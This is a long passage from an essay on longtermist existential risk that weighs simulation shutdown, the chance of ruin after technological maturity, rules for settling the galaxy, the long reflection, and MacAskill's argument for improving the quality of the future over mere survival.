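If the simulation hypothesis is true, the simulators could end our world at any time. Bostrom noted in 2002 that they might do so because of something we did or for reasons that have nothing to do with us. A mature civilization would have no defence, since its settlements and its advisers would all exist in the same computation. A shutdown would count as human extinction if it happened before technological maturity and as subsequent ruination if it happened after.

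There is an argument that maturity itself would make a shutdown more likely. Simulators can save computing power by leaving out details that nobody inside is looking at, but they must carry out any computation whose results the inhabitants use. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Bostrom's estimate that a civilization with the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. Fewer than 10¹² people may live before humanity expands into space. Simulating one second of a mature civilization's computing could therefore take as much computing power as simulating our entire past 10¹⁷ times. In his 2003 paper on the simulation argument, Bostrom suggested that if simulating even one posthuman civilization takes too much computing power, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. The philosopher Preston Greene later argued that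 humanity would risk termination by running ancestor simulations of its own.

The argument assumes that the simulators' computers resemble those we can imagine and that they care how much computation the simulation uses. But the physics of their world might allow far more computation than ours does. The simulators could also run the simulation more slowly, which nobody inside would notice, or stop the inhabitants from building large computers.

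The simulators' motives are just as uncertain. Historians might lose interest once the people they simulate no longer resemble the historians' ancestors. But the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a grabby civilization might simulate others to learn about the values and behaviour of those it expects to meet. Such simulators would be most interested in what happens after maturity and would have a reason to keep the simulation going. Without knowing which kind of simulator is more common, we cannot say whether heavy computing makes a shutdown more or less likely. Our survival so far does not help much either, because it is not evidence of what simulators do when a civilization matures.

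The probability that we are simulated is also hard to estimate. Bostrom argues only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations like ours reach a posthuman stage, almost no posthuman civilizations want to simulate their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Reaching maturity would be evidence against the first, and running many ancestor simulations would be evidence against the second. The value of *q* depends on the probability that we are simulated given that humanity reaches maturity, which should therefore be higher than the probability we assign today.

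Shutdown can add no more to *q* than the probability that we are simulated. If that probability is 30% and half of all simulated civilizations are shut down early, shutdown adds 15 percentage points. Expected value could fall by more than this, because simulators might never provide the computing power for 10⁵² lives, even if they left the simulation running. Nearly all the expected value would then come from the 70% chance that we are not simulated, and the simulation hypothesis would lower the value of reaching maturity by about 30%.

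## Whether anything done now can change the later risk

Nobody alive today can stop simulators from ending the world or decide how aliens will behave in a billion years. Similarly, Bostrom thinks the only way to influence subsequent ruination in general is to avoid the three earlier classes of existential risk.

But avoiding the first three classes does not guarantee the best possible prospects. Suppose humanity could enter maturity with either a setup that has a 10% chance of later ruin or one that has a 40% chance. Both offer good prospects, so neither is a flawed realization. Someone who cared only about avoiding those three classes would have no reason to prefer the safer setup, although its expected value is 50% higher. Work on *q* itself could therefore be valuable, if someone can tell which setups are safer and the difference lasts.

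An action taken now must reduce the later risk for a very long time to have much effect. Suppose a mature civilization on Earth faces a one-in-a-million risk per century for up to ten million centuries. Eliminating the risk in one of those centuries would barely increase the civilization's expected lifetime, while halving the risk in all of them would nearly double it.

### A point off *q* or a point on *p*

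Here *p* is the chance that humanity reaches good maturity, *q* is the chance of ruin afterwards, and *V* is the value of a future that avoids both failures. If failure at either stage leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is *p*(1 − *q*)*V*. Lowering *q* by one percentage point then adds 0.01*pV*, and raising *p* by one point adds 0.01(1 − *q*)*V*. Lowering *q* is worth more whenever humanity is more likely to reach good maturity than to escape ruin afterwards. With *p* at 80% and *q* at 50%, for example, lowering *q* adds 0.008*V* and raising *p* adds 0.005*V*. If *q* is only 10%, lowering it still adds 0.008*V*, but raising *p* adds slightly more, 0.009*V*.

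Late ruin also favours raising *p* over lowering *q*. If a ruined future keeps half its value on average, and *q* is 50% as before, lowering *q* by one percentage point gains only 0.004*V*, while raising *p* by one percentage point gains 0.0075*V*.

The comparison so far assumes that adding a point to *p* costs the same as taking a point off *q*, which is unlikely. People can work on pandemics and misaligned AI now, but nobody can test a constitution for a galaxy. With *p* at 80% and no value after ruin, work on *q* is better at equal cost whenever *q* is above 20%. If a point off *q* costs ten times as much as a point on *p*, work on *q* is better only when *q* is above 92%. If it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 99.2%.

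There seem to be no estimates of the real ratio. The nearest figure is Forethought's guess that work on how good the future will be if humanity survives is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. If lowering *q* is equally hard, Bostrom's practical advice is right for anyone who thinks *q* is moderate, but not for those who share Stone's fear of near-certain ruin, because lowering *q* from 99% to 98% would double the expected value of the future.

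### Rules for a settled galaxy

Most proposals for lowering *q* are about how humanity should spread through space. Ord proposes a common constitution for all settlements and a limit on how many of them could cause a galaxy-wide disaster. In 2026, Stone named three conditions that together make such a disaster nearly inevitable: the actors in space are powerful, their values diverge, and there are a great many of them. Removing any one condition would reduce the danger.

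| Proposal | How it would lower *q* | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common constitution | Forbids hostile acts and preparations for them | Less variety between settlements, and a need for enforcement |
| Settlements that cannot harm the rest | Leaves few places where a galaxy-wide disaster could start | Most people live with simple technology or in virtual worlds |
| Cap on what any actor may own | Keeps everyone below the energy needed for a disaster | An enforcer strong enough to become a tyrant |
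| Settlements that all behave alike | Replaces billions of separate decisions with one | Less freedom to choose values, and shared mistakes |
| Settlements that move apart for good | Puts them beyond each other's reach as space expands | The energy needed to move whole star systems |
| No independent actors beyond the home system | Leaves nobody else to cause a disaster | Nearly all the room for other societies, or nearly all resources if nobody uses the distant stars |

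A cap on ownership would be easy to enforce in one respect, because only the enforcer could legally hold enough resources to defeat anyone who exceeded the cap. But several actors might pool their resources, so the enforcer would have to watch their communications and draw borders between them. Stone sees a deep conflict between such enforcement and free will. He also worries that the enforcer might become corrupt, lose its original values or cause the disaster itself.

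Alternatively, neighbours could combine against anyone who breaks the limit. With billions of civilizations, however, a few would probably decide the limit was foolish and join forces. A reader of Stone's earlier post suggested building a monitor into everyone's machinery. It would look only for dangerous projects, delete all other data and alert others, but it could not use force itself. This seems the least oppressive option, although someone would still have to respond to the alerts.

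No cap would help against dangers that require little energy. Stone is particularly concerned about self-replicating spacecraft and about ideas so contagious and harmful that they could topple a civilization.

Making settlements alike can greatly reduce risk. In Ord's planet model, a million independent settlements face a total risk of 63% per century. If they all ran the same program, they would all make the same choice, so the total risk would be the chance that the program was faulty. Even a 1% chance would be far lower than 63%. Enforcement might also be unnecessary, because advanced civilizations might come to agree on morality, or at least on not destroying the universe. Stone considers this possible agreement one of the best reasons to doubt that the danger is serious.

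Staying at home forever would be self-defeating for anyone who thinks value grows with resources, because Bostrom's scheme would count it as an existential catastrophe. Using distant stars only for energy, or for computers that run happy minds with no control over the outside world, would avoid most of the loss of value. But if aliens exist, no policy of ours can keep the number of powerful actors low, and a civilization that stayed small would have little influence over the others.

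### A long reflection

Humanity could also put off expansion until it knows what it wants and what it has to fear. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the passage in which Ord calls this period the Long Reflection. It would begin once humanity had secured its long-term potential, and people would use it to consider which future to choose. The suggested lengths collected in *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's guess of perhaps a million years. A research agenda quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* suggests the pause might be warranted before an irreversible decision, such as whether to spread to the stars.

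The pause could lower *q* in several ways. Physicists could find out whether anyone can trigger vacuum decay, and governments could agree on a constitution while everyone who had to obey it was still within reach. People might also discover mistakes in their values before sending those values to other galaxies.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity can put safety first and leave the major decisions for later, because eliminating existential risk might itself require momentous and irreversible steps, such as settling space. *Long reflection* adds that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict throughout, so treating them as separate stages may be a mistake. For example, a single ship could start an expansion that nobody could stop, so the ban on leaving would need an authority able to stop every ship. People would have to create that authority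 before they had finished reflecting on whether it should exist.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposal "spectacularly bad". *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that it would limit the ways societies can test themselves against each other. People could still move to a better society, but faster growth or military strength would not count in a society's favour. The ban on settlement would presumably also limit growth eventually, because one planetary system has finite resources.

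These objections are strongest against a pause meant to resolve everything. A more modest pause would postpone only the decisions that can wait. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicitly temporary ban on acquiring or settling resources in space, and clauses that require governments to reauthorize major treaties periodically. Such a ban would still need enforcement, but it would be less likely to become permanent by accident.

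### What waiting would cost

In 2003, Bostrom calculated what humanity loses by delay, which he called astronomical waste. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster contains 10¹³ stars and that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second. If one human mind requires 10¹⁷ operations per second, humanity loses about 10³⁸ lives for every century of delay. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is over ten trillion lives per second.

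Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, even though these numbers seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. If value builds up evenly over a billion years, waiting ten million years loses 1% of it. He therefore held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

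The same reasoning applies to *q*. With *q* at 50%, the delay from a million-year reflection would reduce the future's expected value by a thousandth. The reflection would still be worthwhile if it lowered *q* by more than about 0.05 percentage points. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* sees the long reflection as a way of taking Bostrom's argument seriously, because launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025 might look like an existential catastrophe to wiser people later. The commenter concedes that humanity may never coordinate well enough to wait.

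Bostrom's comparison assumes that delay makes a civilization safer, but waiting is also dangerous. A civilization that faced a 0.01% risk of ruin per century would have a 63% chance of ruin during a million-year wait, which is far worse than losing a thousandth of its time. To keep the chance of ruin during that wait to one in a thousand, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. A ten-thousand-year wait at a risk of 0.01% per century would carry about a 1% chance of ruin. How long a civilization should reflect therefore depends much more on how safe it is while waiting than on how many stars burn unused in the meantime.

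A civilization that waited on a single planet would also have no backups. Ord's planet model suggests settling a handful of places and stopping there. With his arbitrary numbers, a civilization of six planets would have about a 7% chance of ruin in a million years and less than 0.1% in ten thousand years. But even six settlements would create several groups that might later break the agreement to stop.

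A delay would lower *q* most if the main danger is ignorance, for example about physics. It would lower *q* much less if the danger is conflict between groups that already understand each other, and it would not change the intentions of aliens.

Delay is also bad for people already alive. Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people has reason to want advanced technology soon, because otherwise those people would die before it could help them. This reason to hurry applies only until civilization reaches technological maturity. As Bostrom later pointed out, people in a mature civilization might live indefinitely, so they could delay settling space and still live to see it.

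### Leaving it to wiser successors

One objection to planning this now is that later people will do it better, because they will know which dangers are real and how much energy each one takes, while we are guessing. Stone largely agrees. He expects any plan made today to be very bad, and he expects superintelligent AI to replace it if AI alignment succeeds. He thinks working on alignment is more useful now.

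Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers an analogy that supports some trust in successors. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight. Similarly, people who aim for a safe and excellent future might achieve one even if almost all possible futures are worse. But they would have to aim for it, and MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, thinks future people are unlikely to home in on such a narrow target.

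Successors might also inherit decisions they cannot reverse. Forethought considers how people might first divide up the stars. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups most powerful when settlement begins will get nearly everything. If governments auction them, the richest groups will. If defence is much easier than attack, these holdings could last indefinitely, and a wiser generation could do little about a reckless owner. Settlement might become possible soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress, long before people had finished any reflection. Rules enforced by AI could similarly bind later generations.

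A reader of MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* doubts that early control can last, because messages between stars take years and settlements could not stay in close enough contact to avoid drifting apart. Sending identical copies of a rule-enforcing AI on the ships could avoid this problem. But a commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that such an AI would keep learning, and that new evidence might change how it interprets its goals.

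If early rules do not last, Bostrom is nearly right that we cannot change the later risk. If they do last, they could lower or raise *q* for billions of years, depending on whether they are good or bad. Someone who cannot yet tell which rules are good has more reason to keep the first allocations and treaties temporary than to design permanent ones.

Some of this work can start on a small scale. Governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and Forethought thinks their decisions might set precedents for who may use resources in other star systems. It accepts that early work on distant problems is more likely to prove irrelevant. But some opportunities close early, and the value of acting on them can be high even after a 90% discount for irrelevance.

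### Survival or quality

In their 2025 essays, MacAskill and his co-authors argue for improving the quality of the future as well as its chance of happening. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as removing every threat to survival.

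Forethought also expects quality to remain more neglected than survival. The US government values a life at $10 million, so Americans should together be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. There is no comparable demand for a better use of distant galaxies. Forethought guesses that quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected, which roughly cancels its lower tractability.

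This comparison leaves out *q*, because Forethought's model treats later survival as fixed. If later survival can change, the chance of escaping later ruin becomes a third factor. With an 80% chance of early survival, a 50% chance of escaping later ruin and a quality of 10%, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4% of the best feasible value. Removing all the early risk would raise this to 5%, removing all the later risk to 8%, and perfecting the quality to 40%. On these numbers, removing the later risk would add four times as much value as removing the early risk, but only a ninth as much as perfecting the quality.

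In practice, the same work may reduce both the risk of later ruin and the risk of a poor-quality future. MacAskill's goal is what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards the best futures without having chosen one in advance. Existential risk would be very low in such a society, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. A civilization that reached maturity in this condition should have a lower *q* and better prospects.

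One reader of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), who works on AI alignment, thought an estimate of the danger below 10% indefensible, and so denied that survival is close to its maximum. But MacAskill's argument requires only that survival is closer to its maximum than quality is. If the chance of survival were 20% and the quality still 10%, solving the problem of quality would be 2.25 times as valuable as solving the problem of survival. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

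Another reader argued that improving the quality of the future is the safer choice, because survival is good only if the future is good, and a future full of suffering digital minds would not be. A third reader replied that particular measures can backfire. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but they could soon outnumber humans and take political control. MacAskill agreed with both points.

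The disagreement most relevant to *q* is about competition. MacAskill's view is that worlds in need of rescue are probably badly run. A reader objected that competition between scientists, companies and countries has produced much of human progress while also making AI more dangerous, so a world under a single power might be more likely to survive but turn out worse. MacAskill accepted much of the history but doubted that we can infer much about the future from it. If the reader is right, the strong central authority that would best prevent galaxy-wide disasters could also make the galaxy less worth protecting.

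Even people who want a better future may find it easier to agree on preventing disasters than on what that future should be. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. By this reasoning, a treaty could realistically aim to ban experiments that could destroy a galaxy, but a constitution for every future settlement would be much harder to negotiate.
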